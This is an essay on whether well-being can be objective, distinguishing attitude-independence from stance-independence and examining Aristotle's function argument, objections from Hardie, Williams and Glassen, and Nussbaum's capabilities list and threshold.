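# Can human well-being be an objective fact? The Aristotelian and capabilities case and its critics

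## What it would mean for well-being to be an objective fact

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a life goes for the person who lives it. They also call it "welfare", "personal good" or "prudential value". They have argued since antiquity about what it consists in. They have also argued about whether it is an objective fact, meaning that some lives go better than others for the people who live them, whatever those people, an observer or a society think. Aristotle, writing in the fourth century BC, held that it is, and that we can discover it by asking what human beings characteristically do. In the late twentieth century, the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum took up his approach and drew from it a list of opportunities that she thinks every human being should have. Their opponents fall into three camps. Some tie a person's good to that person's own attitudes, some hold that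 a judgement about a good life expresses the attitude of whoever makes it, and some hold that each society sets the standards by convention.

All three camps reject something called "objective" well-being, but they do not all reject the same thing. Much of their dispute is hard to follow without understanding why.

### Good for someone

The important word in the definition is "for". Roger Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, gives the example of a serene painting by Vermeer. Its serenity is a kind of goodness, but it isn't good for the painting. Moral goodness differs from well-being in a similar way. Suppose Ana gives money to a famine charity. Her gift may be morally good, and good for the people who eat because of it, but one can still ask whether giving did Ana any good. Perhaps virtue always benefits the virtuous, as Socrates, Plato and Aristotle each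 tried to show. But they needed arguments to show it, because the two ideas are different. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, adds that it may be a bad thing that a wicked man is well off, which nobody could think without granting that he *is* well off.

Well-being is also different from feeling happy. In everyday speech, happiness is a mood or contentment, and psychologists who study it mostly ask people how satisfied they are. Some philosophers think a good life is simply a pleasant or contented one, but that is a disputed theory of well-being, so the definition should not assume it. Translation adds to the confusion, because Aristotle's word *eudaimonia* often appears in English as "happiness". He meant living and faring well over a whole life, so "flourishing" is a closer translation.

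Philosophers also ask what benefits Ana in itself, rather than what leads to such benefits. A lottery win might improve her life, but only through what the money buys or spares her.

G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that calling a pleasure "good for me" can only mean that the pleasure is good, or that my getting it is good, so "for me" adds nothing. Crisp answers that Moore assumes what he set out to prove, that plain "good" is the only evaluative notion anyone needs. Thomas Hurka revived Moore's challenge in 2021 and Eden Lin replied to it in 2025, so the question is still open. But ordinary deliberation supports Crisp. Someone who weighs a well-paid job against living near her friends is usually considering which would be better for her, rather than which would add more value to the universe.

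### Four families of theory

Hedonism is the view that well-being consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. John Stuart Mill added quality, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare could outrank any quantity of the pleasures people share with animals.

On desire theories, a life goes well for someone to the extent that she gets what she wants. Few philosophers count every passing want. A common version counts only what a person would still want if she knew all the relevant facts.

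According to objective-list theories, several different goods each benefit people directly. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, gives the examples of loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure. The goods need not share an underlying feature, and they benefit a person whatever her attitudes towards them.

Finally, perfectionism equates well-being with developing the capacities that belong to one's nature. If acquiring knowledge is part of human nature, knowledge is good for Ana because she is human.

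A thought experiment from Robert Nozick shows how these views differ. In 1974 he imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she liked, such as that of writing a great novel, for the rest of her life, without her knowing that she was on a machine. If the experiences are pleasant enough, a hedonist has to say that nothing is missing. A desire theorist can say that plenty is missing, since the woman wanted to write a novel and has not written one. A theorist whose list of goods includes achievement will agree that the woman has lost out, but because she has achieved nothing on the machine, which would be a loss even if she had never cared about achieving anything.

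### Listing goods and explaining them

The desire theorist and the list theorist agree here about what the woman lacks but disagree about why it matters. Crisp distinguishes between a theory's account of which things are good for people and its account of what makes them good. Someone might believe that pleasure is the only thing good for people, but that it is good because it fulfils our nature. Crisp would call this person a hedonist about which things are good, but not about what makes them good.

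Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, distinguishes theories that list what is good for people from theories that explain why things are good for them. The first kind resembles the Ten Commandments, which list wrong acts, and the second resembles the theory that acts are wrong because God forbids them. Fletcher puts hedonism and objective-list theories in the first group and desire theories in the second. A desire theory says that things are good for Ana because she wants them, and her desires determine which things those are. Aristotle offered both a list and an explanation, since he said what a flourishing life contains and tied it to the human function, the activity characteristic of our kind. Prinzing, in *Explanatory perfectionism*, likewise reads perfectionism as an explanation, one that is more fundamental than its supposed competitors and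 could in principle underlie them.

Woodard (2012), in *Classifying theories of welfare*, thinks that the usual sorting into hedonism, desire theories and objective lists is harmful because it hides how freely lists of what is good for someone can be combined with explanations of why it is good. In one example, the list is "whatever Ana desires", and the explanation is that Ana fulfils her nature as an autonomous agent by having desires and satisfying them, and that fulfilling this nature is valuable whether or not she cares about it. This theory has a subjective list but an objective explanation. Woodard also allows for explanations that use only natural facts, such as facts about biological function, and for the view that no general explanation exists.

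People can therefore agree about what belongs on the list and still disagree about whether well-being is objective. Two people might both include friendship, though one thinks it benefits Ana because she wants it and the other thinks it would benefit her even if she didn't want it.

### Two questions inside the word "objective"

According to Raibley in *Objectivity/Subjectivity of Values*, evaluative facts are objective if they obtain independently of the beliefs and attitudes "of subjects". For the judgement "this is good for Ana", "subjects" has at least two possible readings, and each raises a different question.

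- Does what is good for Ana depend on Ana's own attitudes? If something can be good for her whether or not she wants, likes or endorses it, it is *attitude-independent*.
- Does the truth of the judgement depend on the attitudes or conventions of the people who make it? If it is true whatever anyone who makes or hears it feels, and whatever a society has agreed, it is *stance-independent*.

We can separate the two with a simple test. For attitude-independence, we hold the judges fixed and imagine Ana's attitudes changing. For stance-independence, we hold Ana fixed, including her wants and circumstances, and imagine different judges or a different society. The test works even when Ana judges her own life. She is then both the judge and the person whose life is judged, and what matters is in which role her attitudes affect the answer.

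In a footnote to *Objective Explanations of Individual Well-Being*, Varelius (2013) shows why independence from a person's own attitudes is not enough to make her well-being objective. If objectivity meant only independence from her desires, another person's irrational opinions could determine her "objective" good, which no defender of objective well-being wants to accept.

Attitude-independence also needs careful definition, because many plausible goods involve attitudes. Friendship, for example, requires some affection. Fletcher therefore distinguishes the claim that a thing is good for someone only if she has a favourable attitude *towards that thing* from the claim that whether she *has* the thing depends on her favourable attitudes. The second claim is true of friendship on any view, but a list theorist can still deny the first, and so can a hedonist. Fletcher imagines an ascetic who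 feels pleasure but wishes he did not, because he fears it will corrupt his soul. Hedonism implies that the pleasure is still good for him, so it counts as an attitude-independent theory, though few people expect it to.

Heathwood draws the line differently, counting a theory as subjective if every basic good in it either attracts a favourable attitude from the person or itself involves one. Fletcher's list consists of achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue, and he says that each of them includes such an attitude. By Heathwood's test his theory therefore seems to be subjective, although he wrote the paper to defend objective lists. Wall and Sobel (2025), in *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, point out that rival ways of drawing the line sort the theories differently and change the force of the classic arguments. The question here is Fletcher's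 narrower one, whether a thing can be good for someone who has no favourable attitude towards it.

### Ana's friendship

Ana and her neighbour have grown fond of each other and talk most evenings. Ana wishes the friendship had never started. She thinks that attachments dull the mind and wants to live without any, and more information would not change her view. Suppose somebody says, "Friendship is good for Ana, though she does not want it." They mean that friendship benefits her in itself, apart from any help the neighbour might give in an emergency. The two questions together give four positions on this claim.

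| | The judgement states a fact that holds whatever speakers feel or societies agree | The judgement expresses an attitude, or a convention makes it true or false |
|---|---|---|
| **A thing can be good for Ana whether or not she wants it** | The sentence is true, and Ana's attitude to friendship is beside the point. *Aristotle; realists with friendship on an objective list.* | A speaker who accepts the sentence expresses support for friendship in everyone's life, or applies the standards of a society that prizes it. *Expressivists with an objective list; conventionalists, where custom favours friendship.* |
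| **A thing is good for Ana only if she wants it** | The sentence is false, and a fact about Ana's desires makes it false. *Desire theorists who are realists.* | A speaker who rejects the sentence expresses support for people living as they wish, or applies the standards of a society that leaves such things to each person. *Expressivists who favour desire-satisfaction; conventionalists, where custom favours choice.* |

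Realist hedonists give the upper left cell's answers to both questions, since they think pleasure is good for Ana whether or not she wants it. They would still call the sentence about friendship false because, in their view, if the evenings are pleasant, the pleasure benefits her in itself and the friendship is only a means to it.

A desire theorist in the lower left cell is a realist about value who thinks that the facts about a person's good are facts about what that person wants. This position surprises people who take "it depends on what she wants" to mean that there is no truth to be had. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes subjective accounts as holding that a person's favourable attitudes "ground true claims about what is good for one". Suppose Ana's aunt insists that the friendship is good for her. On a realist desire theory the aunt is mistaken, however strongly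 she feels, and would be even if the whole town agreed with her. A fact about Ana's desires is still a fact, just as a fact about her blood pressure is. The desire theorist can count any smaller wants of Ana's that the evening talks satisfy, but denies that the friendship as such benefits her.

The upper right cell is the opposite case, an expressivist who holds that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. On her view, someone who calls friendship good for Ana is expressing an attitude, a plan or a norm. This doesn't limit what the speaker may favour, so she may favour friendship even for people who don't want it. Some philosophers have argued that views of this kind, which were developed for plain "good", cannot handle "good for". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) entry questions this, on the grounds that it is unclear why an attitude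 about what is good *for Ana* should be harder to make sense of than a belief about it. The expressivist can even say that friendship would be good for Ana if everybody, including the expressivist, thought otherwise, because she may favour it for Ana in that case too. She belongs in the right-hand column because of her account of what such talk does, but she may hold her list of goods as firmly as Aristotle held his.

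Nussbaum belongs in the upper row, since Raibley counts the capabilities approach among the objective theories of welfare. Her column is less certain because it depends on whether one reads her list of capabilities (real opportunities to do and be certain things) as a finding about human life or as terms that people with different beliefs could agree on.

The two questions are independent, so an argument that bears on one may not affect the other. If someone showed that deprived people can learn to want very little and that their lives are no better for it, that would count against the lower row in both columns, and an expressivist could welcome it. Disagreement between cultures about the good life challenges the left-hand column, if it challenges anything, and is no reason to think that Ana's good depends on what she wants.

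People sometimes call a judgement objective in a weaker sense, meaning that everyone, or every sensible person, would agree on it. Varelius, who uses "realism" for the existence of values independently of anyone's mental states, allows that agreement between people may be the strongest objectivity that values can have, but doesn't settle the question. Agreement is compatible with all four cells. Everyone in town might agree that friendship is good for Ana because they have all noticed the same fact, because they share an attitude, or because they grew up with the same customs. If their agreement *makes* the judgement true, the view is a kind of conventionalism, and a town that agreed on the opposite would be equally right. If their agreement is only evidence, its strength depends on how they reached it, so a town that looked closely at many lives has better evidence than one that inherited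 its opinion.

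## Aristotle's argument from the human function

Aristotle treated agreement as evidence about the good life. In Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he reports that almost everyone calls the highest good *eudaimonia* and takes the word to mean living well and doing well. He sets out to settle their disagreement about what living well consists in. Some people say pleasure, others wealth or honour, and the same man may say health when he is ill and wealth when he is poor.

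The hard question for Aristotle is whether one good ranks above the rest, so that we want the rest for its sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* entry notes that he thinks good things are easy to list, since most people would include friends, pleasure, health, honour and at least some courage.

### The highest good

The first part of the argument runs as follows, in a slightly different order from Aristotle's own.

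1. People do most things for the sake of something else. A saddler makes bridles so that others can ride, and cavalry ride so that an army can win. If there is an end that we want for itself, and for whose sake we want everything else, that end is the highest good.
2. The highest good must be complete, meaning that we choose it always for itself and never as a means. We would choose honour, pleasure and virtue even if nothing came of them, but we also choose them because we expect them to help us flourish. Nobody wants to flourish in order to gain honour.
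3. It must be self-sufficient, meaning that by itself it makes a life desirable and lacking in nothing. Aristotle has in mind the life of someone with a family, friends and fellow citizens, rather than a hermit's.
4. Flourishing passes both tests, but the popular accounts of what it consists in fail. Aristotle calls a life devoted to pleasure a life fit for beasts. Honour depends too much on the people who give it, and those who seek it want good judges to confirm their worth, so they must value the worth more. Wealth is only useful for getting other things. Even virtue falls short if it means merely having a good character, because a virtuous person could sleep through life or suffer terrible misfortunes.

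Critics often accuse Aristotle of starting with a fallacy. Even if every action aims at some end, it doesn't follow that all actions aim at the same end, just as journeys can all have destinations without ending in the same place. *Aristotle on the Best Good* quotes J. L. Ackrill's reply that Aristotle's sentence is a conditional, stating what would follow *if* there were such an end. Aristotle later allows that there may be several final ends, in which case he is looking for the most final of them. He relies on the observation that everybody wants to live well and that nobody wants it as a means to anything else. That seems right, but we learn very little from it, and Aristotle admits that it sounds like a platitude.

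Aristotle's treatment of pleasure is weaker. He dismisses the life of pleasure as "fit for beasts," which is closer to an insult than an argument, and a hedonist like Mill would answer that human pleasures include reading Shakespeare. His argument a few chapters later is better. There he says that an excellent life needs no added pleasure, because people enjoy what they love, and so someone who loves justice enjoys acting justly.

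### From craftsmen to the human good

To say what living well consists in, Aristotle turns to the idea of an *ergon*, which translators usually render as "function".

5. If a thing has a function, its good lies in performing that function well. A flute player, as a flute player, does well by playing well.
6. Human beings have a function. Carpenters and tanners have one, and so do eyes, hands and feet, so it would be strange if a human being as such had none.
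7. The human function must be peculiar to human beings. Plants also feed and grow, and horses and oxen also perceive. What remains is an active life of the part of the soul that has reason. Aristotle includes both thinking and the desires and emotions that can listen to reason.
8. A good performer has the same function as any other performer and carries it out well. A lyre player plays the lyre, and a good lyre player plays it well.
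9. To do something well is to do it with the virtue that belongs to it.
10. The human good is therefore "activity of soul in accordance with virtue". If there are several virtues, the activity must accord with the best and most complete of them. It must also fill a complete life, since one good day doesn't make anyone happy.

By "soul" Aristotle means whatever makes a living thing alive, so plants have souls too. "Virtue" translates *aretē*, which covers excellence of any sort, including the sharpness of a knife. Castiglia and Cohen, in *Nicomachean Ethics 1.7 (1097b20-1098a26) (The Human Function)*, argue on Aristotle's behalf that a thing's nature gives it a goal that it often fails to reach. This is their answer to the possible objection that a dull knife is only meant to cut badly.

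Most scholars take *ergon* to mean a thing's characteristic activity. Baker (2015), in *The Concept of Ergon*, argues that for Aristotle it is sometimes an activity, as seeing is for an eye, and sometimes a product, as a sculpture is for a sculptor. This changes how the argument works. The best thing a sculptor can achieve is presumably a fine statue, which is an excellent version of his *ergon*. Aristotle likewise reasons that the best thing a human being can achieve will be an excellent version of the human *ergon*, which is a certain activity of living.

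Scholars also disagree about which virtue the conclusion refers to. In Book X Aristotle says that the best human activity is contemplation, the exercise of theoretical understanding, so they debate whether flourishing consists in contemplation alone or also in acting justly, bravely and generously. Ackrill and many others think the function argument can support only the broader answer, because the function it identifies includes all rational activity. Baker (2021), in *A Monistic Conclusion to Aristotle's Ergon Argument*, replies that these scholars treat the phrase about the "best" virtue as optional. He argues that if the human good is a human being's *best* achievement, the premises can support a conclusion about the best virtue alone. He adds that the best virtue could in principle be a whole formed by combining all the others, as it seems to be in Aristotle's *Eudemian Ethics*.

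If only contemplation counts, a devoted parent or an honest judge who never studies philosophy has at most a second-best life. Jirsa, in *To ergon tou anthropou*, accepts this result, which Aristotle himself states, but argues that practical wisdom and the moral virtues are still necessary parts of a human life whose highest activity is contemplation. The broader reading is more plausible as an account of well-being, whether or not it is the better reading of Aristotle.

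### Luck

Aristotle doesn't think virtue is enough for happiness. A person needs friends, money and some political power to do many of the things virtue calls for. A generous person, for example, needs something to give. Aristotle adds that lacking good birth, good children or good looks can spoil a person's happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Aristotle explains that such goods matter because someone friendless, powerless and poor will find few opportunities to act well over a lifetime, and will achieve little through them.

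This explanation doesn't fit all of Aristotle's cases. His main example is Priam, the king of Troy, who prospered until old age and then lost his sons and his city. Aristotle says that a good man in Priam's position could never become miserable, because he would never do anything hateful or mean, but that he would not be blessed either. It is hard to believe that Priam lost only chances to act well. The death of his sons seems bad for him in itself, and if so, their lives were part of his good and not just equipment for it.

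Aristotle may not have settled whether external goods are parts of happiness or only means to it. In the *Eudemian Ethics* he divides goods into those inside the soul and those outside it, and looks for the highest good only among those inside. Lee concludes in *The Function Argument in the Eudemian Ethics* that, in this version of the argument, external goods can be means to happiness but never parts of it. The *Nicomachean Ethics* contains passages on beauty and good children that are harder to read this way.

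Aristotle thinks luck has a limited effect on happiness. In his view, small misfortunes hardly matter, and large ones take a long time to recover from. He also thinks anyone who isn't "maimed" in their capacity for virtue can reach happiness through study and care, because leaving the greatest of goods to chance would be a poor arrangement.

### How a contented person can be mistaken

Suppose Ana inherits enough money to live on and spends forty years eating well, sleeping late and watching television. She is contented and would say that she lives very well. Aristotle would say that she is mistaken, even if he accepted her report of how she feels, because *eudaimonia* is not a mood. A human life goes well through the excellent use of certain capacities, and Ana has hardly used hers. This would be a loss to her even if she never felt it.

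The account is therefore attitude-independent. It is also stance-independent, because Aristotle thinks most people in his own society are wrong about the good life. He says the majority prefer a life of enjoyment and find support in powerful men who share the tastes of Sardanapallus, a legendary Assyrian king famous for luxury. On Aristotle's account, being numerous or powerful does not make them right. He still treats popular opinion as some evidence, since he doubts that a view held by many people, or by a few eminent ones, could be wrong in every respect.

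A person's attitudes play a limited role in this account. Aristotle says that nobody would call a man just if he did not enjoy acting justly. Ana couldn't flourish by doing the right things reluctantly, because the right feelings are part of the activity. As with friendship in Fletcher's account, her attitudes help to determine whether she has this good, but not whether it is good for her.

Aristotle thinks, as most modern readers would not, that the fortunes of a man's descendants and friends can affect him after his death. He says it would be "unfriendly" to deny this, but he considers the effect too small to make a happy man unhappy. His position would make no sense if well-being were the same as contentment.

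Among present theories of well-being, perfectionism is the closest to Aristotle's. But perfectionists sometimes describe well-being as a condition that a person reaches, while Aristotle insists that it is an activity. He compares it to the Olympic Games, where the crown goes to competitors and not to the strongest people in the crowd. A perfectionist who adopted his whole view would also have to include a role for friends, money and luck. Objective-list theories can include these more easily, but they usually list goods without ranking them, whereas Aristotle gives virtuous activity the central place. His view is further from hedonism, because he thinks that excellent activity makes a life good and that pleasure accompanies it.

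### Nature and convention

Aristotle knew the view that values are human inventions, which some of the sophists had defended in the previous century. In the third chapter of Book I, he says that fine and just actions vary so much that people may think they exist only by convention. He replies briefly that goods vary in a similar way, since wealth has ruined some people and courage has ruined others, and that in such subjects we should expect claims that are true for the most part. Medicine also has claims of this kind, and health isn't a matter of opinion just because a treatment that cures one patient may harm another.

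Aristotle gives a fuller answer in his discussion of political justice in Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. His opponents argue that what is natural is the same everywhere, as fire burns both in Greece and in Persia. Laws differ from place to place, so they conclude that all justice is conventional. Aristotle replies that some natural things can change, at least in human affairs. The right hand is naturally stronger, yet anyone could become ambidextrous with practice. He agrees that some rules are pure conventions, such as the size of a prisoner's ransom, or whether to sacrifice a goat or two sheep. Before a city lays down such a rule, it makes no difference which one it chooses. He compares these rules to the measures for corn and wine, which differ from market to market. But he thinks other parts of justice are natural, and that one constitution is by nature the best everywhere.

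This reply shows that differences between societies don't prove that their standards are conventional, since natural things also vary. It doesn't show that any particular standard is natural, or how to tell natural standards from conventional ones. Aristotle's examples also concern justice between citizens, and for well-being he relies on the function argument to identify what is natural.

### Whether human beings have a function

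W. F. R. Hardie, in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics* (1965), says that the notion of function "cannot be defended and should not be pressed". His objection is understandable. Knives have a function because people make them for cutting, and carpenters have one because they take up a trade, but nobody takes up being human, and without a creator nobody made us for a purpose.

Aristotle's examples don't remove this doubt. Boise State University's *The Function Argument (Ethics I.7)* (2021) reconstructs his reasoning as the claim that it would be absurd to grant functions to every craftsman and every organ but deny one to human beings. Denying one doesn't seem absurd, since every tool in a shop window has a function, yet the display as a whole need not have a function like cutting or hammering. An organ's function is also relative to a body, and it isn't obvious what larger whole a human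 being serves. Jirsa, who defends the argument, grants that it is neither a valid induction nor a clear analogy, but he thinks the examples make it unlikely that a being with so many functional parts and social roles has no function itself.

A better reply is that Aristotle's audience already knew the idea of an *ergon*, or function, from Plato. In the *Republic*, a thing's *ergon* is what only it can do, or what it does better than anything else. In this sense, seeing is the *ergon* of an eye even if nobody designed the eye. If human beings are the only animals that can guide their lives by weighing reasons, or are much the best at it, they have an *ergon* too.

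On this reading the premise is plausible, but the step to the human good becomes harder. That only humans can do something is not by itself a reason for a human to do it, or to do it well. Baker's account would close the gap, because he holds that for Aristotle, unlike Plato, a thing's *ergon* is the end for which it exists. But then we need to believe that human beings exist for an end. Lee shows that the *Eudemian Ethics* avoids the notion of a *human* function by arguing from the function of the soul, which is to produce life. That argument still identifies each thing's end with its function, so it still relies on purposes in nature. Hardie's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who wants Aristotle's conclusion without his view of nature, unless another account of natural goodness can replace that view, as several modern philosophers have tried to show.

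### Fire-making and contemplating gods

Even if humans have a function, it is unclear why it should consist in what is peculiar to us. Bernard Williams pointed out in 1972 that humans are also distinctive in making fire, having sex without regard to season, despoiling the environment and killing things for fun. If being peculiar to humans were enough to make something good in us, all of these would be parts of the good life. The test also seems to exclude contemplation, which Aristotle wants to keep, because he says that the gods contemplate too.

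Kraut (1979), in *The Peculiar Function of Human Beings*, addresses the problem that gods contemplate too by distinguishing two senses of "human". In a narrow sense, a good is human if it reflects our emotions and our need for one another's company. Moral virtue is a human good in this sense, but contemplation isn't. In a broad sense, a good is human if our valuing it reflects how our nature differs from that of plants and animals. Kraut thinks that Book I uses the broad sense. Aristotle eliminates nutrition and perception because lower forms of life have them, so it doesn't matter if higher beings share what is left. This fits the text well, since Aristotle compares human beings only with plants, horses and oxen. Jirsa prefers to say that human beings and gods contemplate in different ways. A god's whole being consists in contemplating, while a human being contemplates from time to time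 during a practical life.

Neither reply deals with fire-making. Jirsa answers that ethics needs to consider only credible opinions about the good life, and that nobody seriously recommends a life of making fires. This is true, but it means we need some idea of what a good life is before we apply the test.

Aristotle can also answer that Williams compares the wrong things. Aristotle was comparing whole forms of life (growing, perceiving, and acting on reasons), not looking for activities that no other animal performs. People can use reason both to make a fire and to kill for fun, and the next steps of the argument concern which uses of reason are excellent. Aristotle doesn't say which ones are in I.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry records the common complaint that the argument is too general to show that anyone needs justice or courage, as ordinarily understood, to live well. Aristotle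 called his account an outline and filled it in later, virtue by virtue. He also said that his lectures would help only people who had already acquired good habits. One can read this as an admission that he had no argument for anyone else, or as the reasonable point that nobody can study a subject without some experience of it.

### A good human being and a good life for one

Aristotle set out to discover what is good *for* a human being. P. Glassen argued in 1957 that Aristotle had confused this with what makes someone a *good* human being, and had described that instead. In Jirsa's example, sharpness makes a knife a good knife, but it's hard to see how sharpness is good for the knife. Similarly, justice may make Ana a good person, and she may suffer because of it. *Aristotle and Immoralism* (2005) notes that David Bostock seems to consider this confusion the most serious flaw in the *Ethics*,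 though other scholars are not bothered by it at all.

Jennifer Whiting replied to this objection in a 1988 defence of the argument. She argued that what benefits a living thing depends on what kind of thing it essentially is. Nothing is good for a knife, because a knife has no welfare. A cobbler has a welfare, but he is only incidentally a cobbler, so mending shoes well may do him no good. He is essentially a human being, however, so there is a stronger case that a good that belongs to him as a human being benefits him.

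Other readers doubt that Aristotle made the confused inference. According to Lee, the good discussed in the *Eudemian Ethics* is from the outset what is good for a kind of thing, as sight is good for the eye and health for the body. On Baker's reading, in the *Nicomachean Ethics* Aristotle starts from the best thing that a human being can achieve and uses the human function to identify it, so he never has to infer that being a good specimen benefits a person. But an achievement may also fail to benefit the person who achieves it, as when a sculptor's best statue ruins his health and his marriage. Aristotle can answer that the human achievement is different because it consists in living well, which everyone agrees is what people want for themselves. The critic can then ask whether living *excellently*, with justice and courage, is the same as living well in this sense.

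Jirsa suggests that Aristotle would first appeal to pleasure, since people enjoy the activities that are most their own. If someone denied this, Aristotle could only tell them to "go and try".

Whiting's reply seems to me strongest for capacities such as sight, movement and thought. A person who loses one of them is usually worse off, and it's natural to explain this by the kind of creature she is. The reply is weaker for justice. If Ana loses her job for reporting a fraud, Aristotle would say that she has lost something real but that keeping quiet would have been worse for her. He may be right, but the function argument alone doesn't show it, and he would support it with the experience of people who already love acting justly.

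### Women and slaves

Aristotle did not think that everyone could flourish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, he held that all free *males* have from birth the potential to become virtuous and practically wise. In the *Politics* he claims that some people are slaves by nature because they lack the capacity to deliberate, and that women have this capacity but it lacks authority in them. If looking at human nature led such a careful observer to these conclusions, we might well distrust the method.

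The function argument doesn't contain these claims. Its premises concern human beings, including women and slaves. To exclude them, Aristotle had to add the false factual claim that they lack, or can't fully use, the capacity in which the human function consists. Someone who accepts the argument and corrects this claim will conclude, against Aristotle, that slavery deprived people of much of their good, even those who were contented.

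This answers the charge that the argument's logic is corrupt, but not the worry about its application. Aristotle started from the opinions of respected people, who in Athens were mostly free men, and he looked at women and slaves who had been denied schooling and a role in public life. Their conduct was poor evidence of what they could have done. A philosopher who appeals to human nature has to separate people's capacities from the effects of their circumstances. Aristotle failed to do so here, which is a reason to check any such claim against the testimony of the people it concerns.

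## Nussbaum's capabilities approach and how she justifies it

The capabilities approach distinguishes what people do from what they are able to do, which Aristotle conflated when he wrote about women and slaves. According to Knoll's *How Aristotelian is Martha Nussbaum's «Aristotelian Social Democracy»?*, the Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed the approach in the 1980s to measure and compare the quality of life in developing countries. Martha Nussbaum worked with Sen, and from the late 1980s she tried to ground the approach in Aristotle.

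### What income and satisfaction leave out

Economists used to judge a country's development mainly by its income per head. But average income doesn't show who gets the money, and growth doesn't always improve health or education. Nussbaum (2012) compares Indian states, which run their own health and education services. Gujarat and Andhra Pradesh sought foreign investment and grew fast, but did not do well in health or education. Kerala's economy grew poorly, partly because high labour costs drove jobs elsewhere. Yet 99 per cent of its adolescent boys and girls could read, compared with 65 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women nationally. The comparison slightly overstates Kerala's lead, since adolescents have usually had more schooling than older adults, but that doesn't explain why its girls had caught up with its boys.

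One alternative is to ask people how satisfied they are. Sen objects that a single scale of satisfaction combines health, education and political participation, which are different goods. He adds that satisfaction is a state, while people also care about acting for themselves, and that deprived people may have learned to want little.

Another alternative is to compare people's resources, but people need different amounts to do the same things. Suppose Ana and Ben each have £1,000 a month and spend £850 of it on rent, food and other necessities. Ana travels to work, to the shops and to her friends by bus for £40, and has £110 left. Ben uses a wheelchair and the buses have no ramps, so the same journeys would cost him £200 by taxi. That is £50 more than he has, so he stays at home on some days when Ana goes out. Their incomes are equal, but Ben would need £160 a month more than Ana to get about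 as she does and have as much left over.

Sen used the example of a wheelchair user, but Nussbaum, in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, thinks he treated it too much as a matter of bodily difference. She points out that wheelchair racers finish marathons ahead of the runners, so what holds them back in ordinary life is mostly the lack of ramps and lifts. If the city adapted its buses, Ben could make his journeys for £40 and would need no extra income. Custom can have a similar effect, since where families discourage girls from studying, teaching a girl to read costs more than teaching a boy.

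### Fasting and starving

Sen proposed comparing what people can do and be. A *functioning* is something a person actually does or is, such as voting or being well nourished. It need not be strenuous. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, counts lying peacefully in the grass as a functioning. Sen defines a person's *capability* as the different combinations of functionings she could achieve. He speaks of combinations because people can't always achieve together the functionings they could achieve separately. A mother without childcare, for example, may be able to take a job or look after her baby, but not both.

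Sen illustrates the distinction between functionings and capabilities with two people who are not eating, one because he is fasting and the other because he is starving. They may be equally undernourished, and so have the same nutritional functioning. But their capabilities differ, because only the fasting person could choose to eat and be well nourished.

How well this works depends on what counts as a functioning. Crocker, in *Functioning and Capability*, distinguishes several functionings that involve food: choosing to eat, eating, enjoying it, digesting it, being nourished, and the work or play that nourishment makes possible. Sen treats choosing as a functioning in itself, so on his view the two people already differ in what they do, because only one is choosing. Nussbaum treats choice as the voluntary side of an activity, not as a separate functioning.

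Nussbaum divides capabilities into three kinds.

- *Basic capabilities* are the innate faculties that make later development possible, such as an infant's capacity to learn a language.
- *Internal capabilities* are developed abilities and traits. Nussbaum's example is Vasanti, a woman in Gujarat who has learned political skills and lost her earlier fear.
- *Combined capabilities* are internal capabilities together with social, political and economic conditions in which the person can use them. These are the real opportunities that Sen had in mind.

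A society can develop people's abilities and then block their use, for example by educating citizens to argue about politics and then punishing them when they do. It can also open its institutions to everyone but leave many people without the education or confidence to take part. According to Nussbaum, Gujarat has a high rate of political participation but has done much less for the education of women and the poor. She admits that internal and combined capabilities are not sharply distinct, because people acquire most abilities by using them and can lose them through disuse.

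Nussbaum holds that everyone should reach the same level and that those who need more help should get more. This addresses the worry that if basic capabilities, or innate faculties, give people a claim to support, those with greater faculties might seem to have a greater claim. The worry goes back to Aristotle's discussion of natural slaves. Nussbaum applies her view to people with severe cognitive disabilities, for whom a guardian may have to exercise some opportunities, such as voting. She limits it to people who are born to human parents and capable of some active striving, which excludes someone in a permanent vegetative state.

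### Ten capabilities and a threshold

Sen gives examples of important capabilities but no official list. Nussbaum thinks a theory of justice needs one. Her list has changed in detail over the years. The version below is from *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, and each item is something people should be *able* to do or have.

1. Life: living to a normal age.
2. Bodily health: being in good health, including reproductive health, with adequate food and shelter.
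3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, being safe from violence in and outside the home, and having sexual satisfaction and a choice about having children.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: using one's mind with the help of an education and with freedom of expression and worship, enjoying pleasures and avoiding useless pain.
5. Emotions: loving, grieving, and feeling gratitude and justified anger, without fear stunting one's development.
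6. Practical reason: forming an idea of what is good and thinking critically about how to live.
7. Affiliation: sharing one's life with others and caring about them, and having the social conditions for self-respect, including protection from discrimination.
8. Other species: living with concern for animals, plants and the natural world.
9. Play: laughing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, and holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others.

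Much of this resembles Aristotle's view, but Nussbaum does not rank reason highest, as he did. Ball, in *Martha Nussbaum, Essentialism, and Human Sexuality*, notes that she gives affiliation a role in organising the rest of human life, because people exercise most of their important capabilities with and through others. Nussbaum (2004), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, describes Sesha Kittay, a woman in her twenties with cerebral palsy and severe intellectual disabilities. Sesha will never talk or read, but she loves music and hugs her parents. On Aristotle's function argument, she could achieve very little of the human good. Nussbaum thinks Sesha can flourish in her own way with care and company, and that her dignity does not depend on reasoning at all.

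Nussbaum holds that every citizen has a claim to each of the ten capabilities up to a *threshold*, a minimum level below which a society is not fully just, however rich it is. These are combined capabilities, so a legal right alone isn't enough. Women in many countries have the vote but may face violence if they leave home to use it, and Nussbaum would say that their governments have not secured the right. She leaves the details to each country's citizens, legislators and courts. A rule on free speech that suits Germany may be too restrictive for the United States. The standard is still demanding, and Nussbaum (2014) concedes that no nation fully meets it.

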